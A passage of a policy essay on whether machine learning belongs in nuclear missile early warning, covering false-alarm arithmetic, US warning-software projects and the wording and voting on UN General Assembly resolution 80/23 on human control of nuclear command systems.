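The computer made the judgement, whatever method the engineers used. According to the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces post, Oko's designers took particular pride in having computers rather than people assess the signals. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, includes the 1983 alarm and reproduces the BBC article as a report on it. The alarm would probably not belong there under a definition of AI that requires training on data.

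A common objection to AI in early warning is that its users cannot tell how it reached a conclusion, a concern Podvig describes in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2023). Petrov had much the same difficulty with conventional software that he had helped to maintain. His screen showed a verdict and a confidence level but no reasons. The software's written rules did not help him in the minutes he had to decide, though they would have helped the engineers who examined the code afterwards.

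### How often an alarm is genuine

Even a very accurate classifier can produce alarms that are nearly all false, because harmless events are common and nuclear attacks are extremely rare. A rating of "highest" reliability therefore does not necessarily mean that an attack is likely. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose a warning system examines 10,000 harmless events a year and mistakes each for an attack with a probability of one in a million. It then produces 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 false alarms a year, or one a century. Suppose also that real attacks come at a rate of 0.0001 a year, or one in ten thousand years, and that the system detects every one. The probability that a given alarm is genuine is:

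0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

If engineers made the classifier ten times more accurate, still only about 9% of its alarms would be genuine. They would need a hundredfold improvement to reach 50%.

Petrov's argument about the number of missiles fits into the same calculation. Before he counts them, the odds are 1 to 100 that the alarm is genuine. Suppose that one real attack in a hundred would begin with about five missiles, but that half of all false alarms would show about that many. That count is then fifty times more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack, and the odds fall to 1 in 5,000. A leader who expected war and thought attacks came at a rate of 0.01 a year would consider the original alarm 50% likely to be genuine before taking the number of missiles into account.

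The calculation applies equally to hand-written and learned classifiers, because it uses only the error rate. The two may differ in how well engineers can know that rate. Testing alone cannot establish it for either. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million harmless events without a mistake, which would take 300 years at 10,000 events a year. For hand-written rules, they can sometimes calculate the rate from the physics, as they do for receiver noise in a radar, though the Moon alarm showed how much such a calculation can leave out. They can seldom make such a calculation for a large neural network.

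An average error rate can also hide clusters of errors. A classifier might rarely be wrong for most of the year, then make several mistakes within minutes when high clouds and the equinox Sun line up. The five reports in 1983 probably had one cause, so the later ones added little evidence, like the Moon's repeated echoes at Thule. The computer still changed its message from "launch" to "missile strike" as the reports accumulated.

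## Machine learning in current American warning systems

In 2022 a Space Force team proposed training software on records from the infrared warning satellites, so that crews would have fewer false missile tracks to examine. The proposal won an internal competition and $3 million. It is one of the best-documented attempts to use machine learning in American missile warning, but no public announcement appears to confirm that the software was ever put into operation.

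Reports on AI in missile warning often don't distinguish between a request for proposals, a contract, a prototype and software in daily use. The public record is good enough to make these distinctions for four American projects. A military commander has confirmed daily use of machine learning in only one of the four, which watches mainly for aircraft and cruise missiles.

### A filter for false tracks

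Northrop Grumman, an American defence company, took on developing the winning idea, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. Under the plan described in a Space Force account, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), existing software first forms the tracks. The new algorithms then examine dozens of features of each track, such as its motion, speed and altitude, and classify it as real or false in real time. Engineers would add the algorithms without disrupting the existing processing, so the learned part would come between the tracking software and the operator.

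Sodders reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, and that there are some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures cannot both describe the same count, because together they would imply about five real events a month, whereas a single quiet shift at Buckley involves between six and twenty missiles. The 6,500 may be what remains after earlier filtering.

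The main evidence that the filter works is a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks. The study indicated that the software could remove 80% of the false tracks without discarding any real event. Sodders does not say how many of the tracks were real, and the strength of the result depends on that number. If only one in 1,200 was real, the sample contained about 83 real tracks, and keeping all of them would show, with 95% confidence, only that the filter loses fewer than about 3.5% of real tracks. If half the sample was real, keeping every real track would lower that limit to about 0.006%. Both calculations assume that the tracks were independent and that engineers did not train the filter on them.

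*Ground Systems*, an undated Northrop Grumman product page, claims a 70% cut and calls the filter a "concept". The Space Force expected to accept it for operations by March 2025. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also reported that operational use would start that year, in the ground stations of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the satellites then in service. Public sources do not show whether it did. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an overview from an American arms control organisation, describes the software only as under development in 2024. The filter may have entered service without publicity, or the Space Force may have dropped it while replacing the ground system.

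It is also unclear whether operators would see doubtful tracks. John Stengel, a Northrop director, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would mark such a track but still show it to the operator, who would decide. Sodders writes that the purpose is to reduce the number of false events presented to operators, which means the software would remove tracks before anyone sees them.

### The ground system accepted in 2025

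Space Operations Command announced that a warning squadron at Buckley accepted new data-processing software for the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) ground system on 23 September 2025. The software turns raw satellite data into tracks, so it handles detection and tracking, which come earlier in the chain than Northrop's filter.

SciTec (2025), the contractor, says that its processing includes "AI/ML throughout the stack" and makes the system sensitive enough to detect more and stealthier missiles sooner. If so, the system may already be using learned models to identify launches. But SciTec had used almost the same sentence about two years earlier, before it delivered the software, in a Breaking Defense interview that it sponsored, *A major overhaul is coming in software for missile warning*. Neither Space Operations Command nor Space Systems Command, which bought the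 system, mentioned AI or machine learning when it announced the delivery.

A later Firefly Aerospace release, *Firefly's SciTec Achieves Operational Milestone for U.S. Space Force FORGE System*, repeats that SciTec uses AI and machine learning to process the data in real time. It does not name any function a learned model performs. FORGE is in operational use, but the only evidence that it contains machine learning is the contractor's own statements.

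In its interview, SciTec also gave separate dates of 2024 for regional warning and 2026 for strategic warning. The 2025 delivery may have served mainly regional warning, and no public source establishes whether strategic warning has followed.

### Pathfinder and threats from the air

NORAD's Pathfinder has the strongest evidence of use. It combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture and uses machine learning to analyse them. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, said "We're using it today" in a speech reported in Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats it used* (2021). Before Pathfinder, staff in NORAD's regional sectors passed much of their information by telephone.

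Pathfinder's other name, Air Threat Response, describes it better. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it classifies objects and predicts threats, while GovCIO Media's *AI Helps USNORTHCOM Mission with Rapid Distribution of Data* links it to cruise missile defence. None of these accounts places Pathfinder in the satellite and radar chain that warns of ballistic missiles. But cruise missiles can carry nuclear warheads, so a rule on "missile warning" would have to specify whether it covered this system.

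NORAD tested Pathfinder on recorded data from the day in 2015 when a man landed a gyrocopter, a small rotor aircraft, on a lawn in Washington. No single system had given a full view of it at the time. VanHerck said Pathfinder detected it easily. The old and new processing had the same sensor data, so this is the closest these projects come to a direct public comparison of the two. The test is still weak because it covered one event, the engineers knew what they were looking for, and VanHerck did not say how many birds or patches of rain Pathfinder also marked as aircraft. Combining the sensors might have revealed the gyrocopter without a learned model.

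Pathfinder's present status is unclear. In 2021 the Air Force gave the database company Kinetica a five-year contract for it, potentially worth $100 million, according to Host's *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort*. That term should have ended by now.

### A call for automated threat assessment

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that helped NORAD build Pathfinder, now wants software that does more of the interpretation. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals that closed on 24 September 2026, asks for a system that combines radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence reports. The system should classify events, attribute them to a particular actor or weapon, and update its models of weapons' performance in real time, which would extend the work from classification into attack characterisation.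 Results should reach the display within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two.

The alerts would carry confidence scores and could support an analyst, a person supervising the process, or "automated workflows". The software would also send its output directly to other command-and-control software. DIU does not mention nuclear warning, and an automated workflow might only point another sensor at an object. But the wording would also allow a score to trigger action before a person has examined it.

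Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes the project as AI, as DIU does. But DIU lists machine learning, predictive analytics "or" knowledge graphs as acceptable techniques. A knowledge graph is a store of facts and the links between them, and people can write one by hand. A company might therefore meet the AI requirement without a learned model, although DIU prefers bidders who can retrain models in service. DIU appears not to have announced an award, so the project is still only a request.

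Contract announcements can mislead in the same way. In May 2026, SciTec's owner, Firefly Aerospace, announced an Air Force research contract to run deep learning on small processors for detecting and tracking targets, but did not link the work to missile warning (Firefly Aerospace, 2026). In August, it announced a $93.7 million contract to modernise ground-based radars. The August announcement shows a missile-warning radar and describes SciTec as a supplier of "AI-enabled defense software", but does not state that the radar project uses AI (Firefly Aerospace, 2026).

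No reliable public account establishes whether Russia or China uses learned models to process warning data. The lack of evidence is little indication either way, since Oko's algorithm remains unpublished more than forty years after the 1983 alarm. The American projects are publicly known largely because the Pentagon advertises for contractors, who then publicize their successes.

### One formula, two sets of numbers

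Training may change very little in a program. Suppose, to take an invented example, that engineers write a rule to separate missiles from other objects. It calls an object a missile if

0.5 × speed (km/s) + 0.01 × altitude (km) > 3

An engineer chose the weights 0.5 and 0.01 based on what she knew about missiles. Her colleagues later fit the weights to recorded tracks. This training changed the weights to 0.7 and 0.004 but kept the formula and the threshold.

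An object moving at 2 km/s at an altitude of 250 km scores 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 under the hand-set rule, so the software classifies it as a missile. Under the trained rule it scores 1.4 + 1 = 2.4, and the software rejects it. Conversely, an object moving at 4 km/s at an altitude of 80 km scores 2.8 under the hand-set rule and 3.12 under the trained one, so the software classifies it as a missile only under the trained rule.

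The two programs have the same number of lines and run at the same speed. As with the brightness threshold described earlier, only the development records would show which one came from training. If the engineer reviewed the trained weights, agreed with them and typed them into a specification, it would be hard to say whether the rule still counted as learned.

The trained rule is also easy to understand. At 250 km, the hand-set rule accepts anything faster than 1 km/s, while the trained rule requires about 2.86 km/s. An engineer can therefore state exactly which objects the new software will reject that the old software would have accepted, check whether any real missile flies between those two speeds, and change a weight if one does.

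A deep neural network passes its inputs through several layers of calculation. A small one with thirty input features and two intermediate layers of 64 units has 6,209 parameters, and the effect of each depends on the others and on the track being examined. An engineer therefore cannot read the full set of missiles the network will reject from its parameters, though she can test it on many tracks and vary the inputs to see what changes.

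A definition based on training would group the two-weight formula with the network and separate it from the version with hand-set weights. A definition based on whether people can read the decision rule would group the two versions of the formula together and separate them from the network. Northrop's filter could fall into either group under the second definition, because public descriptions state that it weighs dozens of features but don't specify the type of model.

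### Whether learned models fail differently

Most of the failures that critics expect from learned models have already happened with older software. The radar at Thule encountered a condition its designers had not planned for, and Oko's computer issued a false warning with high confidence. Learned models differ from older software mainly in how easily engineers can anticipate a failure, find its cause and fix it without creating another.

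The lack of data from real nuclear attacks affects learned models more than hand-written rules. An engineer can use physics to predict how bright and fast a missile should be, and write a rule for it before anyone has launched one, but a learned model needs examples. If the model classifies each track separately, test launches may be enough, because one missile in a large attack looks much like one missile in a test. A model that also uses the number of tracks appearing at once is riskier. In peacetime records, fifty new tracks in a minute might nearly always be caused by sunlight or a faulty sensor, so the model could learn to dismiss the same pattern in a large attack.

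Developers fill such gaps with simulation. DIU favours bidders who can generate synthetic data, and SciTec told Breaking Defense that it was using simulation to prove its software could handle satellites not yet in orbit. Inknowvation, a site that collects government research awards, lists a 2020 award that followed the usual sequence. The contractor first tried prototype learning algorithms for missile-defence radars on a substitute problem, then planned to validate them on measured and simulated data.

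A model trained on simulated data can inherit the simulator's errors. If the simulator makes rocket exhaust 20% too bright, the model learns the wrong brightness. It scores well in tests that use the same simulator, but may then reject real missiles as too dim. Engineers who used the simulator to set a brightness threshold by hand would make the same mistake, but they could check that one number against measurements of real exhausts.

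The Pentagon has limited capacity to run independent tests. Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reports that its chief testing office lacks suitable facilities, tools and expertise for evaluating major weapons against emerging technologies, including AI. Sherman (2025), in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding*, describes gaps in the simulations used to assess new missile defences. Both reports concern weapons more than warning software, so they are only indirect evidence about the filters.

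Conditions in service also come to differ from the training data. Northrop used archives of SBIRS tracks, but the satellites are changing. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of the previous generation and is preparing to field a new warning architecture. Foreign missiles change too, and Stengel said that developers must add new weapons to the training scenarios. A model could therefore be least reliable when a state first uses a new missile. Hand-written tracking equations can also fail then, but an engineer can calculate what a short formula will do with an unfamiliar object.

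An adversary might cause a failure deliberately. If it knew the thresholds of a hand-written filter, it could try to design a missile that stayed below them. Small, carefully chosen changes to an input can also reverse the answer of many neural networks. Making such changes to the way a rocket's exhaust appears to a distant satellite would be far harder than altering a photograph. The training data may be an easier target. Records of real launches include an adversary's own tests, so it has some control over the examples from which the filter learns. No such attack on a warning system is publicly known.

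Confidence scores are another hazard, one known since at least 1983. A score of 99% is meaningful only if about 99 of every 100 alerts with that score are correct, and engineers can check this only for the kinds of event they have recorded. DIU wants "high-confidence notifications" about objects that are close together when the data are degraded, but a well-calibrated system should often report low confidence in those conditions. DIU also requires transparent reasoning and documentation of the training and test data, which would help evaluators find scores that are too high. It is much less certain that a deep network can faithfully explain its reasoning within two seconds.

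### What learning could improve

One argument for machine learning is that it could reduce the crew's workload. If Sodders's 6,500 monthly events all reach operators, one arrives every six or seven minutes on average. If nearly all are false and the filter removes 80% of those, the interval grows to about half an hour. Several crews may share the work, which would make the intervals longer for each crew, but operators would still have about five times as long for each remaining event. Operators who dismiss false events all day may also become too quick to dismiss a real one.

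False tracks are likely to become a bigger problem. Stengel said that more sensitive sensors produce more of them, and SciTec told Breaking Defense to expect the same from the satellites now under development. Engineers could compensate by raising a hand-set threshold, but they would then miss the dim missiles that the new sensors were meant to detect. A learned model can weigh many features together. For example, it might keep a faint track that accelerates like a rocket and reject a brighter one that does not. Engineers could write that rule by hand, but thirty features form 435 pairs, and anyone is unlikely to set a sensible threshold for each.

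Hand-set filters also hide real objects. According to Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification*, Pathfinder analyzes radar data that older processing discards as clutter to avoid confusing the operator. American forces in the Middle East have used its algorithms to identify drones. VanHerck said his command had previously used only 2% of the data from radars across Canada and Alaska, GovCIO Media reports. Some of the remaining 98% contained aircraft, though much of it was presumably worthless. A state that banned learned models from warning would keep the older filters and continue to miss the objects they hide.

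Pathfinder's supporters say it also saves time. Mike Brown, then DIU's director, said officers had about twelve minutes to decide on a suspected air attack, and that the shared picture had "cut minutes off that". He presumably meant that they needed less time to understand the situation, which would leave them more time for judgement. VanHerck went further and spoke of days of warning, Defense Daily reported. Warning that early can only come from signs of preparation, which are more ambiguous than a rocket's exhaust, and VanHerck gave no rate of false predictions.

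Some proposed benefits of AI do not require machine learning. Agahi suggests that AI could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, but American software already did this in 1980. She also suggests using AI to detect faulty sensors. A model might catch faults nobody had anticipated, but the remedy for the corrupted messages of June 1980 was error-checking codes, which are ordinary software.

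To measure how much learning itself contributes, engineers could tune a hand-written filter and train a learned one on older recorded tracks, then run both on newer ones. They would set each filter to lose the same share of real tracks and count the false tracks each left behind. No public account of these projects includes such a test. The 80% figure compares Northrop's filter with the existing output, so it does not show what a better hand-written filter could have achieved with the same $5.4 million budget.

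### What a filter can hide

Any filter that removes false tracks can also remove a real one, whether people wrote the filter or trained it on data. Suppose a filter wrongly hides one real track in a thousand. If its errors were independent, it would have a one in a thousand chance of hiding a single missile and a one in a million billion chance of hiding all of five missiles. But five missiles of the same unfamiliar type share the features that cause the filter to misclassify them, so it could easily hide all five.

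Ground radar would probably still detect an intercontinental missile that the satellite filter had hidden, since radar data do not pass through that filter. Leaders would lose up to about ten minutes of warning. If the filter hid a regional missile, troops within range might get no warning.

Cutting false tracks by 80% would also do less to prevent a nuclear false alarm than the figure suggests. Even if serious false alarms also fell by 80%, the chance that an alarm was genuine would rise only from 1% to about 5% in the invented example for 1983. Serious false alarms would probably fall by less, because the easiest tracks to remove are those that least resemble missiles. The reflections that caused Oko's false alarm, for example, had already passed the system's checks.

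Hiding tracks also makes a learned filter harder to correct. Its developers train it on operational records, in which people's judgements presumably help establish which tracks were real. If the filter hides a real track, no operator judges it. Unless another sensor reveals the mistake, the track may enter the next training set labelled as false, and retraining would reinforce the error. A filter that marks doubtful tracks but leaves them on the screen, as Stengel described, avoids much of this problem, though it saves the crew less work.

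Crews could instead review a random sample of the tracks the filter hides. If it hid 5,200 tracks a month, checking one in twenty would mean reviewing about nine a day. Crews would soon notice if the filter often hid real missiles. If it hid only one real missile a month, they would find one every twenty months on average.

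## Nuclear pledges and UN resolution 80/23

At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised that people will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly went further and demanded human control over all nuclear command, control and communications. No nuclear-armed state voted for that resolution. None of the pledges, nor the resolution, defines AI, so it depends on their exact wording whether they apply to a 1960s radar computer or to a machine-learning filter for missile tracks.

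### The decision and the steps around it

China and the United States made the narrowest pledge. On 16 November 2024 they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", words that also appear in UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The pledge doesn't depend on a definition of AI, because it keeps the decision from any machine, however it was built. But it covers only the decision, not what happens before it, including the warning, or after it. For example, it would not cover software that checked whether a launch order was authentic and passed it to missile crews.

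France, the United Kingdom and the United States have used broader wording since 2022. Their joint statement of 31 October 2025, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), repeats the promise of human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. "Executing" covers the transmission of orders. "Informing" should cover at least part of the warning system, since a report of incoming missiles is the most important information a president would have.

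The three governments do not define "critical", so it is unclear how much of the warning system their pledge covers. If an action is critical whenever leaders would have received different information without it, almost every step qualifies. For example, if the software had not declared a detection at minute one, the crews would have had no track to assess and the President would have received no briefing.

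If an action is instead critical only when nobody can correct it afterwards, a false detection is not critical, because crews can dismiss it, as they routinely did in 1979 and 1980. A filter that removed a real missile's track from the screen would come much closer to being critical, because no operator could correct the removal. A filter that only marked the track as doubtful would not be critical, because the operator could overrule it. Public accounts conflict on whether Northrop's filter removes tracks or marks them, so under this definition nobody outside the programme can tell whether the pledge applies.

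The word "informing" has no time limit. An intelligence estimate that a rival is preparing for war, written with the help of a machine-learning model, might inform a president's decision months later. The three governments presumably did not mean to include such estimates, but only the word "critical" excludes them.

The wording probably does not cover preparations for war. Even if a computer had ordered the bomber crews to start their engines in June 1980, that would not have been a decision to use a nuclear weapon.

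Both pledges use the verb "maintain", which implies that current practice already complies. Software already detects and tracks missiles automatically, so the three governments presumably believe either that these steps are not critical or that a crew's later review is enough human involvement. On either view, a learned model could do the same work. The pledges therefore allow legacy automation without mentioning it, but they do not distinguish it from machine learning.

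Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 deals mainly with what happens after a decision to use nuclear weapons. In it, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It mentioned the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires a positive human action. Validation and execution both follow the decision, and a warning satellite is not obviously a weapons system. Congress thus addressed the danger of software launching a weapon without an order, but did not expressly address that of software misleading the person who gives the order.

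### What the resolution covers

Mexico introduced the draft of resolution 80/23 on 30 October 2025 in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Its delegate said that consultations had begun in July and that the draft would create no new mechanism and cost nothing, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an unofficial automatic transcript. The resolution is the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Like other Assembly resolutions on disarmament, it is a recommendation, so even the word "demands" creates no legal duty.

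The resolution opens with nine introductory paragraphs, the first four of which cover nuclear disarmament, the prevention of nuclear war and the spread of AI through armed forces. In the fifth, the Assembly expresses concern that AI-driven decision-making could reduce human control, distort the conditions in which leaders decide and leave them less time, "particularly" at critical stages "such as decision to launch". The words "particularly" and "such as" imply that the Assembly also had earlier stages in mind, and the time leaders have depends heavily on warning.

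The sixth paragraph lists technical limitations of AI. Biases in training data affect only learned models, and "hallucinations", which are plausible but invented outputs, affect mainly them, so the drafters were probably thinking of machine learning. But the list also includes malfunction, exploitation and intrusion, which can affect any computer. The faulty chip at NORAD in 1980, for example, produced a misleading output without any AI involved.

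In the seventh and eighth paragraphs, the Assembly takes note of the two pledges. It credits the broader one only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States repeated it with them on the day the committee voted. In the ninth, the Assembly welcomes the use of AI to help verify disarmament.

In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly demands that people keep control and oversight of the "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons". It adds that these include systems with AI, which implies that the demand also covers systems without it. The demand is therefore technology-neutral, which means it applies to a function whatever kind of software performs it. Nobody has to define AI to apply the demand to the 1960 computers at Thule or to a neural network.

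The paragraph does not specify how much human control is enough. A radar may test millions of cells a second, and nobody could approve each result, so the demand must apply to the system as a whole. Even then, it can be unclear whether a system complies. If Podvig is right that Oko's computer forwarded its alarm automatically in 1983, Petrov could dispute the alarm but not stop it. The Soviet Union could still have argued that the system was under human control because officers at higher command centres could reject the alarm.

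"Oversight" is easier to apply. Before the alarms of June 1980, NORAD's staff could not see the messages that its equipment was sending to other command posts, so they were not overseeing it in any ordinary sense. Paragraph 1 would have given NORAD a reason to install the display it added afterwards, but a rule about AI would not have, because the equipment contained no AI.

The Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on command, control and communications systems that "integrate artificial intelligence". The policies should affirm that people will keep control and oversight of these systems, and that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Which systems the policies should cover depends on the definition of AI. SIPRI's use of the term includes rule-based software, which would bring in every automated warning system in service.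 If AI means only trained systems, the request would not apply to a state whose software is entirely hand-written.

The word "integrate" extends even the narrower usage to some hand-written software. If engineers insert one learned filter between hand-written tracking software and the operator, the warning system as a whole integrates AI, so a policy on it would cover the hand-written parts as well. A government could avoid this by describing the filter as a separate system, and the resolution gives no method for deciding where one system ends and another begins.

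"Initiate decisions" is also ambiguous. The natural meaning is that no machine may decide to use nuclear weapons, but it could also mean that no machine may start the process that leads to such a decision. Existing software does this whenever sensor data pass a preset threshold and trigger an alert. A government that accepted the second meaning and counted rule-based software as AI would be promising to switch off its automatic alerts. The drafters surely did not intend that, but a careful defence ministry lawyer might still object to the phrase.

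It is also unclear whether paragraph 2 applies to India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states. India described itself to the committee as "a responsible nuclear weapons state" and said it would not join the treaty as anything else, according to UN Transcripts. Paragraph 1 does not raise this question because it names no group of states.

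Neither paragraph mentions early warning. The United States treats it as part of NC3, but the phrase "command, control and communications" does not mention sensors, and a government could classify its warning satellites as intelligence systems instead. It could also argue that the satellites are not systems "of nuclear weapons" because they warn troops of conventional missiles too. The Assembly's concern about misleading outputs and lost time is a good argument against such a reading, but it appears only in the resolution's introduction.

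The table compares the texts on the assumption that NC3 does include warning.

| Text | What people must control | Warning software if "AI" includes written rules | Warning software if "AI" means trained systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China affirmation | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Outside | Outside |
| France, UK and US wording | Actions critical to informing and executing that decision | Inside where critical | Inside where critical |
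| Resolution 80/23, paragraph 1 | All NC3 systems | All inside | All inside |
| Resolution 80/23, paragraph 2 | NC3 systems that integrate AI | All inside | Inside only where the system has a learned part |

The definition of AI changes the result only for paragraph 2, the weakest of the four. That paragraph urges states to publish a policy and invites them to tell other governments about it voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

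In paragraph 3, the Assembly calls for "common understandings" and confidence-building measures in disarmament forums. These could in principle include definitions of AI and of human control. Paragraph 4 places the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's eighty-first session.

### The vote

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, and the other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

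The official United Nations voting list also records separate committee votes on two paragraphs. The paragraph on AI's technical limitations passed by 94 to 8, with 47 abstentions, which was less support than the resolution as a whole received. Pakistan voted for that paragraph but abstained on the whole text. South Korea voted against the paragraph and abstained on the whole text. China and India abstained on both.

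The other separate vote was on paragraph 4, which only returns the subject to the agenda. It passed by 101 to 7, with 43 abstentions. RSIS (2026) considers the resolution a key platform for continuing dialogue about human control, but five of the states whose systems are at issue (France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voted against paragraph 4.

The committee did not vote separately on paragraph 1 or paragraph 2, so the votes do not show whether any nuclear-armed state would have accepted the technology-neutral demand by itself.

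### The reasons that nuclear-armed states gave

Russia's delegate objected to the initiative on 30 October, telling the committee that states did not yet agree on what the basic terms meant, mainly "AI" and "human control". He argued that any commitment made without agreed language would be speculative and open to varied interpretations. He also called the initiative premature, objected to separating nuclear AI from wider questions of strategic stability, and wanted the discussion to take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons.

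The complaint about AI has some force against paragraph 2, whose scope depends on how AI is defined, but almost none against paragraph 1, which applies to every system regardless of the definition. The complaint about human control is stronger because both paragraphs depend on that concept and the Assembly did not explain it.

However, a definition alone probably would not have changed Russia's vote. Russia also voted against paragraph 4, which would have given states another chance to negotiate a definition. A week later, in a debate on a broader resolution about military AI, its delegate said that exaggerating the risks was unacceptable and that AI in weapons could reduce errors and miscalculation, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

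India made a milder version of the same point when it explained its abstention on 3 November. Its delegate said that AI in nuclear command was a complex subject that needed further deliberation, "including about concepts on which there is a lack of common understanding", but he did not name the concepts. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) also records India's view that AI might improve nuclear command systems and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. In the same statement, India affirmed that humans would make its decisions to use nuclear weapons, which is close to the US–China affirmation.

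France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave a different reason. In their joint statement, they complained that the resolution does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and then repeated their own commitment. They did not mention definitions or object that paragraph 1 covers too much, although their own wording is narrower in one important respect. They promise human control over critical actions and keep the power to judge which actions are critical, whereas the Assembly demands control over the systems without that qualification.

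China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all explained their votes on other resolutions on 30 October, but none of them gave a reason for its vote on the AI text at that meeting or on 3 November. One or more of them may have done so on 31 October, when delegations also explained votes. Pakistan's support for the paragraph on technical limitations suggests that it did not object to the Assembly's account of the risks, but it is weak evidence of what Pakistan did object to.

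No delegation argued on 30 October or 3 November that the resolution would cover existing automation, and the argument is also absent from the joint statement of 31 October. One might expect this objection, since the broad sense of AI would bring every warning radar under paragraph 2. Governments may have assumed that AI meant machine learning, thought that their crews already provided enough control, or not considered the question. The debate does not show which of these explanations is correct.

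Switzerland, which has no nuclear weapons and voted for the resolution, came closest. It abstained on the paragraph about technical limitations because the references to malfunction, exploitation and intrusion seemed to "conflate general digital risks with AI-specific vulnerabilities". The Swiss delegate wanted the description of risks to separate the failures of ordinary software more clearly from those of AI, but did not ask for an exemption for older systems. Switzerland also thought the text neglected the particular difficulties of human control over nuclear weapons.

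The failures of 1960, 1979, 1980 and 1983 suggest that Switzerland was right about the drafting, but that separating the two kinds of risk would not make the rule safer. General digital faults caused nuclear false alarms. If the Assembly had removed these faults from the text to make it more precise, it would have left out the risks with the best historical evidence.

### How supporters read the text

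Some states that voted in favour described the resolution as if it concerned only the launch decision. Australia welcomed it as a signal about "human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is the scope of the US–China affirmation, not of paragraph 1. Iran said states must never delegate nuclear decision-making to autonomous systems. Zimbabwe wanted neither "computer systems" nor AI to make decisions related to launch, which would cover hand-written software as well as learned models.

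These statements weaken the case for reading the resolution as a norm on early warning. In a dispute over a warning satellite, a nuclear-armed state could quote the resolution's supporters to show that they had launch decisions in mind. But the text of paragraph 1 plainly covers more than the launch decision, and Mexico's title refers to command, control and communications systems as a whole.

Egypt said that the text had lost much of its ambition during the negotiations, and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". Switzerland praised Mexico for making the text more focused and balanced to broaden support. The changes may have won votes like Switzerland's, but they did not win over any nuclear-armed state. Japan, an American ally, also valued the revisions but abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities.

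France, the United Kingdom, the United States, India and Japan made that complaint about balance, as did Australia and Switzerland, which voted in favour. It is therefore the most common objection among the states that explained their votes, and a sponsor could address it without changing the definition of AI. The sponsor would only need to add a sentence acknowledging that AI might, for example, reduce false alarms or detect faulty sensors. That would be a small concession, but the evidence for those benefits is still thin, and the sentence might not change any votes.

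### Where the issue goes next

The Assembly adopted the broader resolution on military AI, 80/58, on the same day as resolution 80/23, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Under resolution 80/58, states were to hold a three-day informal meeting in Geneva in 2026, and the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, was to send a factual summary to the First Committee at the eighty-first session. The meeting was about military AI in general rather than nuclear command specifically, so it could help with definitions but was unlikely to settle how a missile warning system should work.

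Definitions were also a problem for the broader resolution. Belarus abstained, complaining that the text did not clearly define its key concepts or distinguish between types of weapon. The resolution still received 167 votes in favour without defining AI. China and India did not vote against either resolution. Neither resolution required any state to change its software.

The American position is now a larger obstacle than the wording. The United States explained its vote against the broader resolution by saying that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It had supported a similar text a year earlier, according to Bjertén and Varella (2025) in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, an editorial for a newsletter on the First Committee. They also report the American argument that deciding the future of AI at the UN would grossly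 violate national sovereignty. A better definition would not answer this objection, because it is to the UN's role. But the United States had repeated its promise of human control over critical nuclear actions only days before the vote, so it may still accept a commitment of that kind outside the UN.

*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis by the Indian think tank ORF, attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. Even a perfect definition of AI would remove none of these obstacles, but clearer definitions could still make a small difference, especially for India, which cited conceptual uncertainty as one reason for abstaining.

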